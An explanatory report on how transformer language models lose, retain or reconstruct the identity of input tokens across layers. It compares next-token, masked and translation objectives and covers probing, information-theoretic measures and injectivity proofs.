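# How language models lose, keep or rebuild the identity of input tokens across layers

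## Token identity, layers and the three training objectives

In a transformer trained to predict the next token, it becomes harder from layer to layer to identify an input token from its vector. In a transformer trained to fill in missing tokens, information about the input token also declines through the lower layers, but it returns near the output. In a translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, this information declines much less, and most of it remains at the top layer.

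In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) obtained all three results from models with the same architecture, training data and starting weights. What the results mean is less settled. Following the disagreement requires some idea of how a transformer turns words into vectors, what each of the three models has to produce, and what it means for a vector to "contain" a word.

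### From tokens to hidden states

The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of items. Common words usually have their own entries, so "the cat sat on the mat" is six tokens. A rarer word such as "catamaran" may be split into two or three tokens. The token identity at a given position is the vocabulary entry that appears there. In the example sentence, the first and fifth positions have the same token identity, "the".

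The model looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the network encodes word order. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each of these vectors has 512 numbers. Token identity is never clearer than at this stage. The vectors for the two occurrences of "the" contain the same embedding and differ only in the positional part, and the vector for "cat" contains no information about the rest of the sentence.

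A stack of layers, six in the base model, then transforms the vectors. Each layer takes in one vector per position and returns a new one, called the hidden state for that position at that layer. The token "cat" therefore has six hidden states in addition to its embedding, and the question is how much information about the token each of them still contains.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, uses the vector at each position to compute three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update "sat", the model takes the dot product of the query at "sat" with the key at every position and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax then turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. If "cat" gets a weight of 0.7, most of what arrives at "sat" comes from "cat". The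 base model runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. The second part is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention.

The residual connection matters most for what happens to a token's identity. Each of a layer's two parts adds its output to the vector it receives, so if x is the input and F(x) is what the part computes, the result is x + F(x). Leaving one complication aside for now, the last hidden state at "cat" is therefore the original embedding plus everything that twelve steps have added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and notes that information added to it persists unless a later layer deletes it. The paper also reports hints of such deletion,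 as some attention heads and feed-forward neurons appear to read information and write back its negative.

In this picture, "cat" stays by default, and its fading needs explaining. But the picture is a simplification, which Elhage and colleagues worked out mainly on very small next-word predictors and without normalization. In the design of Vaswani and colleagues, a normalization step follows every addition and rescales the sum, so the embedding's share of the vector can shrink as layers add other material, even if no component specifically removes it.

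### What each model must produce at "cat"

Training compares the model's predictions with the right answers and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The right answer at a given position is called the output label. The three kinds of model differ in the input they receive and in which positions, if any, have a label.

A left-to-right language model predicts the next token from the current and earlier ones. Its input is x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ and its output label is xₜ, which it predicts from the top hidden state at position t − 1. In "the cat sat", for example, it predicts "sat" from the hidden state at "cat", which depends only on "the" and "cat". The attention calculation excludes all later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

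A masked language model uses the text on both sides of a token. It cannot be trained to predict every token from the full sentence, because each word could indirectly "see itself" and the task would be trivial. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, avoided this by choosing 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of those behind a special mask symbol, and training the model to predict the original token at each chosen position. In a six-token sentence, about one token is chosen. If it is "cat", the model typically receives "the", a mask, and "sat on the mat", and the label at the second position is "cat". The other five positions have no label in that round.

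A translation encoder is the half of a translation model that reads the source sentence, again with access to the context on both sides of each token. The other half, the decoder, writes the translation one token at a time, applying attention to the encoder's top hidden states at each step. In a German translation of the example, the decoder produces "Katze", and the encoder doesn't have to produce anything directly at "cat". Training still shapes the encoder's hidden states, because the decoder's errors depend on them.

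A hidden state helps predict a label, but Voita and colleagues stress that it also supplies information to other positions. For example, to continue "the cat sat" sensibly, a left-to-right model needs information about "cat" in the hidden state at "sat", and attention can get it only from the position of "cat". In either language model, no attention layer follows the top layer, so the hidden states there serve only to predict the label. In a translation encoder, however, the decoder draws on the top layer.

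### Information in bits

We can measure how much information about a word a vector has lost using mutual information, which is the average number of bits that knowing one variable provides about another.

Suppose the second word of the sentence is equally likely to be "cat", "dog", "cow" or "hen". Singling out one of four equally likely words takes two yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty, or entropy, is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A vector that takes a different value for each word removes all of it and carries 2 bits about the word. Now take a vector with one value for "cat" and "dog" and another for "cow" and "hen". Whoever sees it knows whether the animal is a pet or a farm animal and still has to guess between two. One bit of uncertainty remains, and the vector carries 1. In symbols,

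I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the word beforehand and H(X | Y) is what remains, on average, after one has seen the vector. Here that is 2 − 1 = 1. A vector that has nothing to do with the word leaves the uncertainty where it was and carries 0 bits.

Real hidden states are harder to treat this way. They consist of hundreds of continuous numbers, so researchers can't list their possible values and have to approximate the mutual information. Mutual information also doesn't depend on how the word is encoded, so a vector that stores it in an elaborate cipher carries the same 2 bits as one that stores it openly.

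### Whole layers and single positions

By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does (I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)). Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this to neural networks. Each layer computes its output only from the layer below, so if one layer loses information about the output label, no higher layer can recover it. The same argument holds for information about the input. It also holds for networks with residual connections, because the vector that these connections carry forward is part of the layer below.

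The inequality is consistent with what happens in the masked language model, where the hidden state at a position loses information about the word and regains it in later layers. The inequality applies to all six hidden states of a layer taken together, but the measurements concern the hidden state at one position. Through attention, that state depends on the previous layer's hidden states at the other positions as well as its own.

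In the example of the four animals, the hidden state at "cat" might carry only 1 bit about the word after layer 3: whether it is a pet or a farm animal. If attention in layer 1 copied the word's full identity to the position of "sat", and it is still there after layer 3, attention in layer 4 can move the missing bit back. The hidden state at "cat" then carries 2 bits again. The hidden states at all positions together carry 2 bits throughout. If the hidden states in layer 3 together did not distinguish "cat" from "dog", layer 4 could not do so either.

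The second route is to infer the word from the rest of the sentence, which requires no copy of the word. Cats sit on mats more often than cows do, so "mat" is evidence for "cat", and attention can bring that evidence to the animal's position. When a mask has replaced "cat" in the input, this is the only route available. Voita and colleagues noted that information lost from an entire layer could not return in later layers, and took its apparent return at a single position as a sign that the extra information came from other tokens in the context.

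Left-to-right models are much less able to recover a token's identity at its own position once it has been lost there. In "the cat", the hidden state at "cat" can draw only on itself and on "the". Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so "the" holds no copy of "cat" to restore. Attention can add only what the preceding text suggests about the word, which is very little after "the" alone.

### Linear probes

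The other common way to find out what a hidden state contains is to train a much smaller model on it. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. For a hidden state h, it computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts only W and b, not the original model. If the property is token identity, the possible answers are vocabulary entries, and the probe's accuracy on held-out text shows how often weighted sums of the numbers in h are enough to identify the token.

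In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers, called probes, at many points in image classification networks. In ResNet-50, a probe naming the object in a picture was wrong 99% of the time on the raw input and 31% of the time after the last of sixteen blocks. The layers added no information about the picture but rearranged what was there until a linear classifier could use it. Alain and Bengio concluded that such networks are more about computationally useful representations than about information content in the strict sense.

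They also explain that the top layer is special because training directly optimizes it to make the output label linearly separable. In the example, the top hidden state at "cat" must therefore make "sat" easy to read in a left-to-right model, and "cat" easy to read in a masked model, at least when "cat" is among the chosen tokens.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between hidden states and a property, but the estimate depends on the probe. A linear probe may miss information that the vector encodes nonlinearly. A more powerful probe may find that information, or it may memorize patterns from its own training data, so that its score reflects the probe more than the model. Some researchers therefore prefer simple probes, while others argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information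 present. A high score also does not establish that the model uses the property for its predictions.

From here on, this report calls token identity readable if a simple measure, such as a linear probe or a check of which hidden states lie close together, finds it in a single hidden state. Token identity is recoverable if one can work it out by any means, including running the model on candidate inputs. Any readable token is also recoverable, but a token can remain fully recoverable even when its score on a simple measure falls.

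The 2019 finding has three main interpretations. Voita and colleagues hold that the training objective determines what each layer keeps, so information about the input is lost where it does not help produce the output. A second view is that the input token can be recovered at every layer, even when simple measures fail to detect it. A third is that language models combine the pieces of a word such as "catamaran" into a representation of the whole word, and the separate pieces fade because they are no longer useful.

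## The view that the training objective decides what each layer keeps

When a left-to-right model learns to predict "sat" from the hidden state at "cat", its training doesn't reward it for keeping "cat" in that state until the final layer. Voita and colleagues build on this to argue that the training objective governs how hidden states change from layer to layer, including what they take in from other positions and what they lose. In the abstract of the published version, they write that the choice of objective "determines this process". This causal claim rests on how they set up the experiment.

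### One design, three objectives

All three models use the six-layer base design of Vaswani and colleagues, in which the feed-forward network widens each vector from 512 to 2,048 numbers and then narrows it back to 512. The translation model also has a six-layer decoder, but the analysis covers only its encoder. The two language models have only an encoder stack, with the same settings.

The text comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that publishes training data. The main runs use its 2017 English-German set, which has 5.8 million sentence pairs. The translation model learns to produce the German half of each pair from the English half, while the language models train on the English half alone. All three models read the same English sentences and share a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the same random starting weights, an optimizer and a learning-rate schedule. But the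 masked model ran for 1 million steps, because earlier work had reported that its objective needs many, while the other two ran until they converged.

Voita and colleagues repeated the experiments on English-French data from 2014. They set aside 2.8 million of its 40.8 million sentence pairs for analysis and trained on sets of 38 million, 5.8 million and 2.5 million. They also trained on 2.5 million English-German pairs and varied the random starting weights. They report the same findings in every case, across a fifteenfold range in the amount of training data. However, all of these models have six layers, so the repeats don't show what happens in deeper models.

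### Turning hidden states into clusters

Estimating mutual information from hidden states requires sorting them into a countable set of values. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) sorted each neuron's activation into bins, but their layers had at most 12 neurons. For a hidden state of 512 numbers, even two bins per number would give 2⁵¹² combinations, far more than there are hidden states to sort.

Voita and colleagues used clusters instead. They took the 1,000 most frequent tokens, including both whole words and pieces of words, and collected the hidden states of 5 million occurrences at each layer of each model. They then divided these hidden states into 10,000 clusters with a version of k-means. K-means places centre points among the vectors, assigns each vector to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The rest of the calculation uses only the cluster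 label of each hidden state, not its 512 numbers.

The rest is counting. If T is the token and C the cluster, then

I(T; C) = Σ p(t, c) log₂ [p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of token and cluster, and each probability is a share of the occurrences. With 5 million hidden states in 10,000 clusters, a cluster holds 500 on average. If all 500 belong to "cat", the cluster label settles which token it is. If half belong to "is" and half to "was", one bit of uncertainty remains for those 500. The estimate is high when most clusters contain a single token, and it drops as they mix. With 1,000 equally frequent tokens it could reach log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The real ceiling is lower, because a token such as "the" is far more common than most of the others.

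This test gave the masked model intact sentences without masks, so the token at each position was both the input and the token the model should output.

### Three curves

In the left-to-right model, the estimated information about the input token keeps falling through the top layer. It falls much less sharply in the translation encoder, so training for translation slows the loss. In the masked model, it falls until the top two layers, where it rises again. Voita and colleagues call the fall context encoding and the rise token reconstruction.

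They published the curves only as plots, without listing the values, so the finding is about the curves' shapes rather than specific numbers of bits. They describe the masked model's curve as the surprising one. It is also the hardest to explain as a general loss of information that happens in any stack of layers, because with the same architecture and the same sentences, the curve rises at the end under one objective and falls under another.

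Because any such estimate is uncertain for large vectors, Voita and colleagues checked the result with a measure that needs no clusters.

### The neighbour test

This test measures how often a model's hidden states for one word lie closest to other hidden states of the same word. Voita and colleagues drew 100 word types at random from the 5,000 most frequent (an appendix mentions 200 groups) and gathered 1,000 occurrences of each. To make the test harder, they added 9,000 hidden states for each word, taken from the ten tokens with the closest embeddings. For "is", the likely confusions include "are", "was" and "were". They took each hidden state of "is", found its closest neighbours among the 10,000, and computed the percentage that also belonged to "is". If a layer did not distinguish these words at all, about one neighbour in ten would match by chance.

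The curves look very similar to those from the clusters, although the test uses a wider range of words and compares each with its closest competitors. The shapes are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of k-means. However, both measures depend on which hidden states lie close together, so both would miss anything that distance doesn't capture.

A two-dimensional map of the hidden states for "is", "are", "was" and "were" shows the same pattern within one group of words. The states of the four words mix more with each layer in the left-to-right model and, to a lesser extent, in the translation encoder. For the masked model, Voita and colleagues masked 15% of the tokens, as in training. The masked positions form a separate cluster in the first layer, then group by word in higher layers.

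*Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, the web summary by Voita and colleagues, presents the neighbour test under the heading "MLM best preserves token identity", where MLM stands for masked language modeling. Because the masked model's curve dips before the top layer, the heading most plausibly means that this model separates words better than the translation encoder at the top layer, despite losing more in between. However, they chose the confusable words separately for each model, so "is" may have been compared with different words in each. Comparisons between the layers of one model are therefore safer than comparisons between two models at the same layer.

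### The information bottleneck

Voita and colleagues explain the curves with the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. The aim is to replace an input X with a compressed version X̃ that carries as much as possible about an output Y and as little as possible about everything else in X. In symbols, one chooses X̃ to maximize

I(X̃; Y) − β I(X̃; X),

where β is a positive number that sets the price of each bit kept about the input.

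We can see what this does using the four equally likely animals from the previous section, with β = 0.5. We score three vectors for each of two output labels. The first vector distinguishes all four animals, the second distinguishes only pets from farm animals, and the third distinguishes nothing.

| What the vector distinguishes | Bits about the animal | Score if the label is "pet" or "farm animal" | Score if the label is the animal itself |
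|---|---|---|---|
| All four animals | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Pets from farm animals | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the same input, the label alone determines which information is worth keeping. If the label only distinguishes pets from farm animals, the best vector no longer separates "cat" from "dog", but it keeps everything if the label is the animal itself.

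Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that the layers of a deep network approach this optimum step by step. Voita and colleagues reason that if the output label determines which information is relevant, their three models, which have different labels, should keep and lose different information even when they read the same sentences.

The weakest part of the argument is the β term, which penalizes a hidden state for the information it keeps. Language model training minimizes prediction error, which includes no such penalty. With β = 0, the vector that distinguishes all four animals scores at least as well as the others in both columns of the table. The pressure to discard information must therefore come from somewhere else, and Voita and colleagues infer it from the curves without measuring it. One plausible source is the limited size of the hidden state. The output layer has to score about 32,000 possible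 tokens from 512 numbers, and any information about the current token that remains in those numbers may disturb the scores.

### The two jobs of a hidden state

The bottleneck principle concerns a whole input and a whole output, but the curves describe single positions. Voita and colleagues apply the principle to single positions using the two roles of a hidden state described in the previous section, predicting its own label and supplying information to other positions.

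They found direct signs that hidden states supply information to other positions. They blocked all attention to one token at one layer, then used a form of canonical correlation analysis to compare the hidden states at the other positions with those from an ordinary run. This statistical method measures how closely two sets of vectors correspond, allowing for linear transformations. Rare tokens influenced the other positions more than frequent ones did. In the left-to-right model, the rarest tokens had an extreme influence at every layer, but this disappeared when training replaced some input tokens with random ones. Hidden states in that model thus still supply information to other positions in layers where their own token is already becoming harder to recover.

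#### Why the left-to-right curve should fall

In a left-to-right model, each position must supply information about its own token to later positions and also predict the next token, and these two jobs require different information. Later positions may need information about "cat", but the label at this position is "sat". Once attention in the lower layers has passed on what later positions need, only predicting the label matters. The current token still helps with that, since "sat" is more likely after "cat" than after "carpet", but much of what distinguishes "cat" from similar tokens is no longer relevant.

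If this view is right, information about the next token should increase as information about the current one declines. Voita and colleagues found both trends when they measured the mutual information between hidden states and the input token, and between hidden states and the output label. They also found that, towards the top of the left-to-right model, a hidden state's nearest neighbours become less likely to share its preceding token and more likely to share its next one. The model hasn't seen the next token when it computes the hidden state, so the increase in shared next tokens can only reflect prediction.

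Voita and colleagues found the same pattern in grammatical information. They labelled each word with a supertag, a detailed grammatical category that describes what the word combines with on its left and right. The left-to-right model first accumulates information about the left-hand part of the supertag, then loses it while building up information about the right-hand part. Like information about the current token, information about earlier words seems to fade because it is no longer needed.

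Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, observed the shift from current to next token in larger models. Gemma-2-2B uses the same table of vectors for input and output tokens, so they could compare each hidden state with the table and list the closest tokens. Over 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text, they counted how often the five closest tokens included the input token or the next token. The input token appears more often in the early layers and the next token in the late ones, with the switch at around layer 17 of 26. For example, in the phrase "the intensities of its", the hidden state for "of" decodes as "of" in the lowest layers, then as meaningless matches, and from layer 21 as "various", "its" or "the". Using related measures, they found similar transitions at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

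Lys and colleagues also tested whether leftover information about the current token interferes with predicting the next one, as the bottleneck argument requires. They trained small 12-layer models with a modified residual connection, αx + F(x) in place of x + F(x), with normalization inside F. An α below 1 weakens what the layer below passes on. When they had the models learn where to apply this weakening, it ended up at the end of the stack, where the next token has to be produced. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points on four text collections.

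The location fits the objective view, but the gain is small, and weakening the residual connection weakens everything it carries, including the current token. When Lys and colleagues attenuated a single layer they had chosen themselves, the first layer gave the best result. That would be odd if the current token did harm only by competing with the prediction. The experiment suggests that carrying old information up to the output does some harm, but it doesn't show that this harm produces the 2019 curve.

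#### Why the translation curve should fall less

The translation encoder is not trained to predict a label at "cat", so no label competes with the identity of the word there. Because the decoder reads the encoder's top layer, the position keeps supplying information to other parts of the model through the last layer. When the decoder produces "Katze", the position of "cat" is the natural one for it to attend to.

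This also allows for the mild decline, because a translator does not need every distinction between English words. "Big" and "large" can both become "groß", so an encoder loses little if their hidden states move closer together. Other words, such as "bank", can't be translated without context, so their hidden states have to make room for it. Voita and colleagues say only that the exact identity is likely to be useful to the decoder.

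The amount that each layer changes the hidden states also supports this view. Voita and colleagues compared each layer's hidden states with those of the layer below. In the translation encoder, the changes shrink steadily towards the top, as expected if the layers first refine a word with context and then change it little. The two language models show no such steady decrease. Voita and colleagues also connect their account to an older result by Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), who tested how well phrase labels could be predicted from each layer of recurrent networks. In a language model, performance rose up to a certain layer and then dropped, while in a translation encoder it kept rising to the top layer.

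#### Why the masked curve should dip and recover

The masked model is trained to predict the original token at the same position, so its top layer must identify that token. The recovery follows directly from this objective. The same reasoning explains why the masked model can end up scoring higher than the translation encoder in the neighbour test, since the encoder only has to support a good translation.

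The dip does not follow as easily from the training objective. For intact text, a model could pass the token unchanged through six layers and output it. In the table above, the vector that keeps everything is the best choice whenever the label is the animal itself, and nothing in the bottleneck formula requires the model to lose the token's identity and then recover it. Voita and colleagues propose that the lower layers gather information about the surrounding words and produce a more general representation of the token, which the upper layers turn back into a specific one. They saw the same two stages in a test on randomly replaced tokens, where the original and the replacement can be told apart.

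Two further measurements fit this account. In the masked model, the words on either side of a token influence its hidden state more up to the second layer and less after that, as would be expected if the model first collected context and then identified the token. How much a token's representation changes also depends on how common the token is. In the translation encoder and the lower layers of the left-to-right model, frequent tokens change more than rare ones. In the upper layers of the masked model, rare tokens seem to need larger changes, presumably because they lie further from any general representation that the context suggests.

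### What happens to word order

The vector that enters the first layer also encodes the token's position. Position is a good test of the objective view because the masked model's label depends much less on position than on the word. Voita and colleagues took many occurrences of the same word, found the five closest hidden states to each, and averaged the difference in sentence position between each occurrence and its five neighbors. If a layer keeps position, close hidden states should come from similar positions.

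Both language models gradually lose information about position, and the translation encoder keeps it best. A map of the hidden states for "it" in the encoder's last layer shows them still ordered by position. The masked model recovers the token's identity near the output but not its position. If upper layers generally tended to restore their input, the model would have recovered both. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the model recovers the information it has to output.

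A later paper, *Give it Space!* (2026), examines masked encoders in which a linear probe finds position information up to the second-to-last layer but hardly any in the last. The paper's hypothesis is that the model removes position information because the prediction layer uses the entire hidden state. The experiment compared two versions of an encoder that stores position and meaning separately. Position information dropped sharply in the last layer only in the version where the prediction layer used both parts. In this setup, then, the demands of masked prediction were enough to remove part of the input information from the last layer. The experiment concerns position, and its result can't be assumed to hold for token identity, which masked prediction needs.

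### Networks that have learned nothing

If training for an objective causes the loss, an untrained network should not show it. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018), which came before the 2019 study, compared a network with random weights to networks trained to model language, translate, predict neighbouring sentences, or reproduce their own input. All were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and was standard before the transformer.

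Zhang and Bowman turned to word identity to explain why the random network had done surprisingly well at grammatical tasks, in which small classifiers took its hidden states as input. At tagging parts of speech, it reached nearly 94%, against 97% for the best trained model. They suspected that the classifiers had simply memorized which tags go with which combinations of words, which would work only if the words could be identified from the random network's hidden states. To check, they trained classifiers with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to identify a word a fixed number of steps away from a given hidden state. In "I love NLP", for instance, the classifier might have to identify "I" from the hidden state at "NLP". The candidates were about 1,000 medium-frequency words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Every trained network did worse than the random one.

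Voita and colleagues take this as support. Training pushes a network to turn words into whatever helps with its task, and the network loses details that do not help. Random weights scramble the words without preserving some distinctions at the expense of others, and a classifier with enough examples can learn to undo much of the scrambling. Voita and colleagues write that an untrained network "is not forced to forget input information". Zhang and Bowman also cite Conneau and colleagues (2018), who found that untrained networks beat many trained ones at tasks that included predicting which words a sentence contains.

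This support is fairly indirect. The classifiers had to name neighbouring words, so the result concerns what a hidden state holds about its context, not the identity of its own token. The networks were also recurrent. An LSTM must carry earlier words forward in its hidden state, whereas a transformer can retrieve them through attention.

The networks trained to reproduce their own input pose another difficulty for this view. They did this almost perfectly, so the words must have been available somewhere in them, yet Zhang and Bowman found that all the trained networks scored lower than the random one. The view can explain this if such a network keeps each word in the hidden state at that word's position and has no reason to copy it to the neighbouring states. But then a low score on this test does not show that a network as a whole has lost the words.

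*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) reports no such lead for the untrained network. Badger froze several models and trained a decoder to reconstruct a 512-token text from a single vector, the last hidden state at the final token. The decoder got 4.7% of the tokens right with an untrained transformer, 5.0% with one trained to predict the next token, and 33.5% with an autoencoder trained to regenerate its input from that vector.

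The gap between 5.0% and 33.5% is strong evidence that the objective matters, since the architecture and vector size were the same. Badger's explanation, which is close to that of Voita and colleagues, is that predicting one token usually takes only a handful of earlier ones, so a next-token model can do this without storing the whole text in its last hidden state. However, training for next-token prediction did not lower the score below that of random weights. Fitting 512 tokens into one vector is much harder than keeping one token at its own position, and an untrained network fails at it for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Badger's result therefore does not contradict Zhang and Bowman's, but it shows that untrained networks do not preserve their input better than trained ones in every sense.

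### The pattern in larger models

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found a broader kind of compression that also depends on the training objective. They measured the entropy of one text's hidden states within each layer, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation and high when the variation is spread evenly across many directions. In Pythia, a family of left-to-right models, this entropy drops markedly in the middle layers, and the drop deepens as training proceeds. In BERT, Devlin and colleagues' masked model, it stays high across its layers.

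Skean and colleagues also tested image models. One that predicts each patch from the earlier ones showed the same dip in the middle layers, while four with other objectives behaved differently. They therefore attribute the dip to next-item prediction, whether the items are words or patches. The dip also grows during training, which fits the idea that networks learn to discard information.

However, this comparison used existing models that differed in training data and size, so it lacks the controls of the 2019 study. Mamba's results also count against an explanation by objective alone. Like Pythia, Mamba learns to predict the next token, but its architecture doesn't use attention, and its entropy stays much flatter across layers. Entropy also doesn't show which information is lost, because hidden states can concentrate in fewer directions and still differ enough to tell one token from another.

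In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested how well input tokens can be identified from the hidden states of recent models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. For each layer, they trained a linear probe that maps a hidden state to a new vector and picks the token whose input embedding is closest to that vector in direction. The probe's accuracy is high in the early layers and lowest around the middle of the stack, then partly recovers before dropping again near the output. Rizwan and colleagues link the final drop to the training objective, in line with the 2019 account.

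The recovery in the upper layers is new, since the left-to-right curve of 2019 falls without interruption. That may be because six layers are too few to show such a rise, or because clusters and a trained probe pick up different things. The rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer discards a little more of what the label does not need. A left-to-right model can hardly restore a lost token from its context, so most of what the probe finds again in the upper layers must have been in the hidden state all along, in a form the probe could not use in the middle layers.

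## The view that the input token stays recoverable at every layer

The partial recovery that Rizwan and colleagues found suggests that the low scores in the middle layers came from their probe rather than from a loss of the tokens. Some researchers go further and argue that transformers discard nothing about their input, so a falling curve means only that one particular measure captures less of it. The evidence comes partly from an experiment on a masked model and partly from a mathematical proof about left-to-right models.

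### A learned map back to the input

In the upper layers, attention links hidden states that each mix information from many words, although diagrams usually draw it as a link between two words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a hidden state still corresponds to its word closely enough to justify such diagrams. They ran 408 sentences (21,723 tokens) through BERT-base, a 12-layer version of Devlin and colleagues' masked language model.

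For each layer, they trained a linear map to estimate, from a hidden state, the vector that entered the first layer at the same position. They then found the token in the sentence whose input vector was closest to this estimate. The token at "cat" counts as identified if the closest input vector is that of "cat", and not that of "sat" or "mat". They tested the map on different sentences from those used to train it.

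At the last layer, the map identified 93% of the tokens. Brunner and colleagues also compared each hidden state directly with the input vectors, without a map. This worked well up to layer 4, after which the share of identified tokens fell steadily. The hidden states were the same in both versions, so much of this fall reflects a change in how the vectors encode the token, and multiplying by a single matrix can largely undo that change. The lookup worked better when it compared the vectors' directions rather than the straight-line distance between them, so they suspect that BERT stores identity mainly in a hidden state's direction. Tokens remain identifiable even though, by another measure in the study, each token contributes less and less to its own hidden state.

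They also tested each layer's map on all the other layers. The map for layer 1 gets worse quickly with depth and identifies fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map for layer 12 identifies 94% at its own layer, and its accuracy rises almost steadily as it is applied to earlier layers. The encoding of a token therefore changes with depth, but part of it stays the same throughout. A plausible reason for the difference between the two maps is that a token can be identified in many ways at layer 1, some of which later layers overwrite, while a map trained on layer 12 can use only what remains. This test also does not show the dip that Voita and colleagues found in the middle of their masked model.

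However, the test is easier than the figure of 93% suggests, because the lookup compares each estimate only with tokens from the same sentence. Brunner and colleagues give the average sentence length as 58 tokens, although 21,723 tokens in 408 sentences comes to about 53. Either number is far smaller than a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In "the cat sat on the mat", the estimate for "cat" only has to be closer to "cat" than to the other words in the sentence, so it would still pass if it were closest to "dog". A hidden state that recorded only "some pet" could pass this lookup but would do badly in the neighbour test of Voita and colleagues, where the alternatives are similar words.

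The target vector causes another problem, because it contains the token's position as well as its embedding. Each position occurs only once in a sentence, so a map that recovered only the position could in principle identify every token. Brunner and colleagues reply that BERT loses much of its position information after layer 3 (Lin et al., 2019), while tokens remain identifiable up to the top layer. Position alone therefore can't explain the result at layer 12. It may still help in the lowest layers, which would account for some of the layer-12 map's rising accuracy there.

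A high score at the top layer of a masked model is expected under the objective view too, so left-to-right models are the harder test of the claim that nothing is lost.

### Why two texts almost never share a hidden state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in a left-to-right transformer, the function from a text to the hidden state at its last token is injective with probability one. Injective means that different texts always give different hidden states. The result holds both at the start of training and after any finite number of training steps, even though several parts of a transformer look as if they must lose information. For example, normalization gives nearly the same output for a vector and its double, and a weighted average can be the same for different sets of values.

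Although the theorem is about last tokens, it also applies to the hidden state at "cat" in "the cat sat on the mat". Later tokens don't affect that hidden state, so it is identical to the last hidden state of the two-token text "the cat". If the theorem holds, no other text within the model's length limit, such as "the dog", can have the same last hidden state.

A toy network with a single weight w can illustrate the proof. Suppose it represents "cat" by 1 and "dog" by 2, and turns an input x into the hidden state x² − wx. This gives 1 − w for "cat" and 4 − 2w for "dog". The difference is 3 − w, so the two hidden states are equal only when w = 3.

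#### Collisions have no volume

A transformer has millions or billions of weights, but its formula is built from sums, products, exponentials, division by positive numbers and a smooth activation function in the feed-forward part. Functions built this way are real-analytic, meaning a power series describes them exactly around every point. Such a function can't be zero throughout a region of weights unless it is zero everywhere.

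Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between the hidden states of two texts. Either the two hidden states are equal for every choice of weights, or the weights that make them equal form a set with no volume, like the single point w = 3 on a line or a curve on a sheet of paper.

Nikolaou and colleagues construct by hand one setting of the weights that separates the two texts, which is enough to rule out the possibility that they collide at every setting. If the texts differ in their last token, they switch off the layers' contributions, so that the last hidden state is just that token's embedding plus the position vector. If the texts differ earlier, as in "the cat sat" and "the dog sat", they make one attention head at "sat" attend almost entirely to "cat" or "dog" and copy that token's identity.

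#### Random weights miss them

Training starts from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. The probability of drawing exactly 3 from such a distribution is zero, as is the probability of landing in any set with zero volume. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length can receive only finitely many texts, so the weights that make any two of them collide still have zero volume in total.

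#### Training does not reach them

This step matters most for the dispute with the objective view, because a left-to-right model might gain from merging "cat" and "dog" if similar words tend to follow both. To make training favor the merger in the toy network, we can set the loss to (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3, where the two hidden states collide. Gradient descent with a step size of ¼ halves the distance to 3 at every step, so w moves from 1 to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75. After 20 steps, the hidden states of "cat" and "dog" still differ by about two millionths.

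The toy network would land on 3 from any starting point if the step size were exactly ½, so the proof has to rule out such updates. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with the determinant of the update's Jacobian, which measures how much a training step stretches or shrinks a small region of weights. For a transformer with the usual prediction loss and step sizes between 0 and 1, they show that the determinant is zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. A training step therefore can't move a set of weights with nonzero volume onto the weights that produce collisions. The argument also covers training on small random batches of text.

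#### Every layer, with some exceptions

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to each layer separately. At a given layer, either no setting of the weights gives every text a different hidden state, or almost every setting does. Since one attention head is enough to distinguish any two texts, the second case should hold at every layer of an ordinary transformer. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the result from hidden states to the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs.

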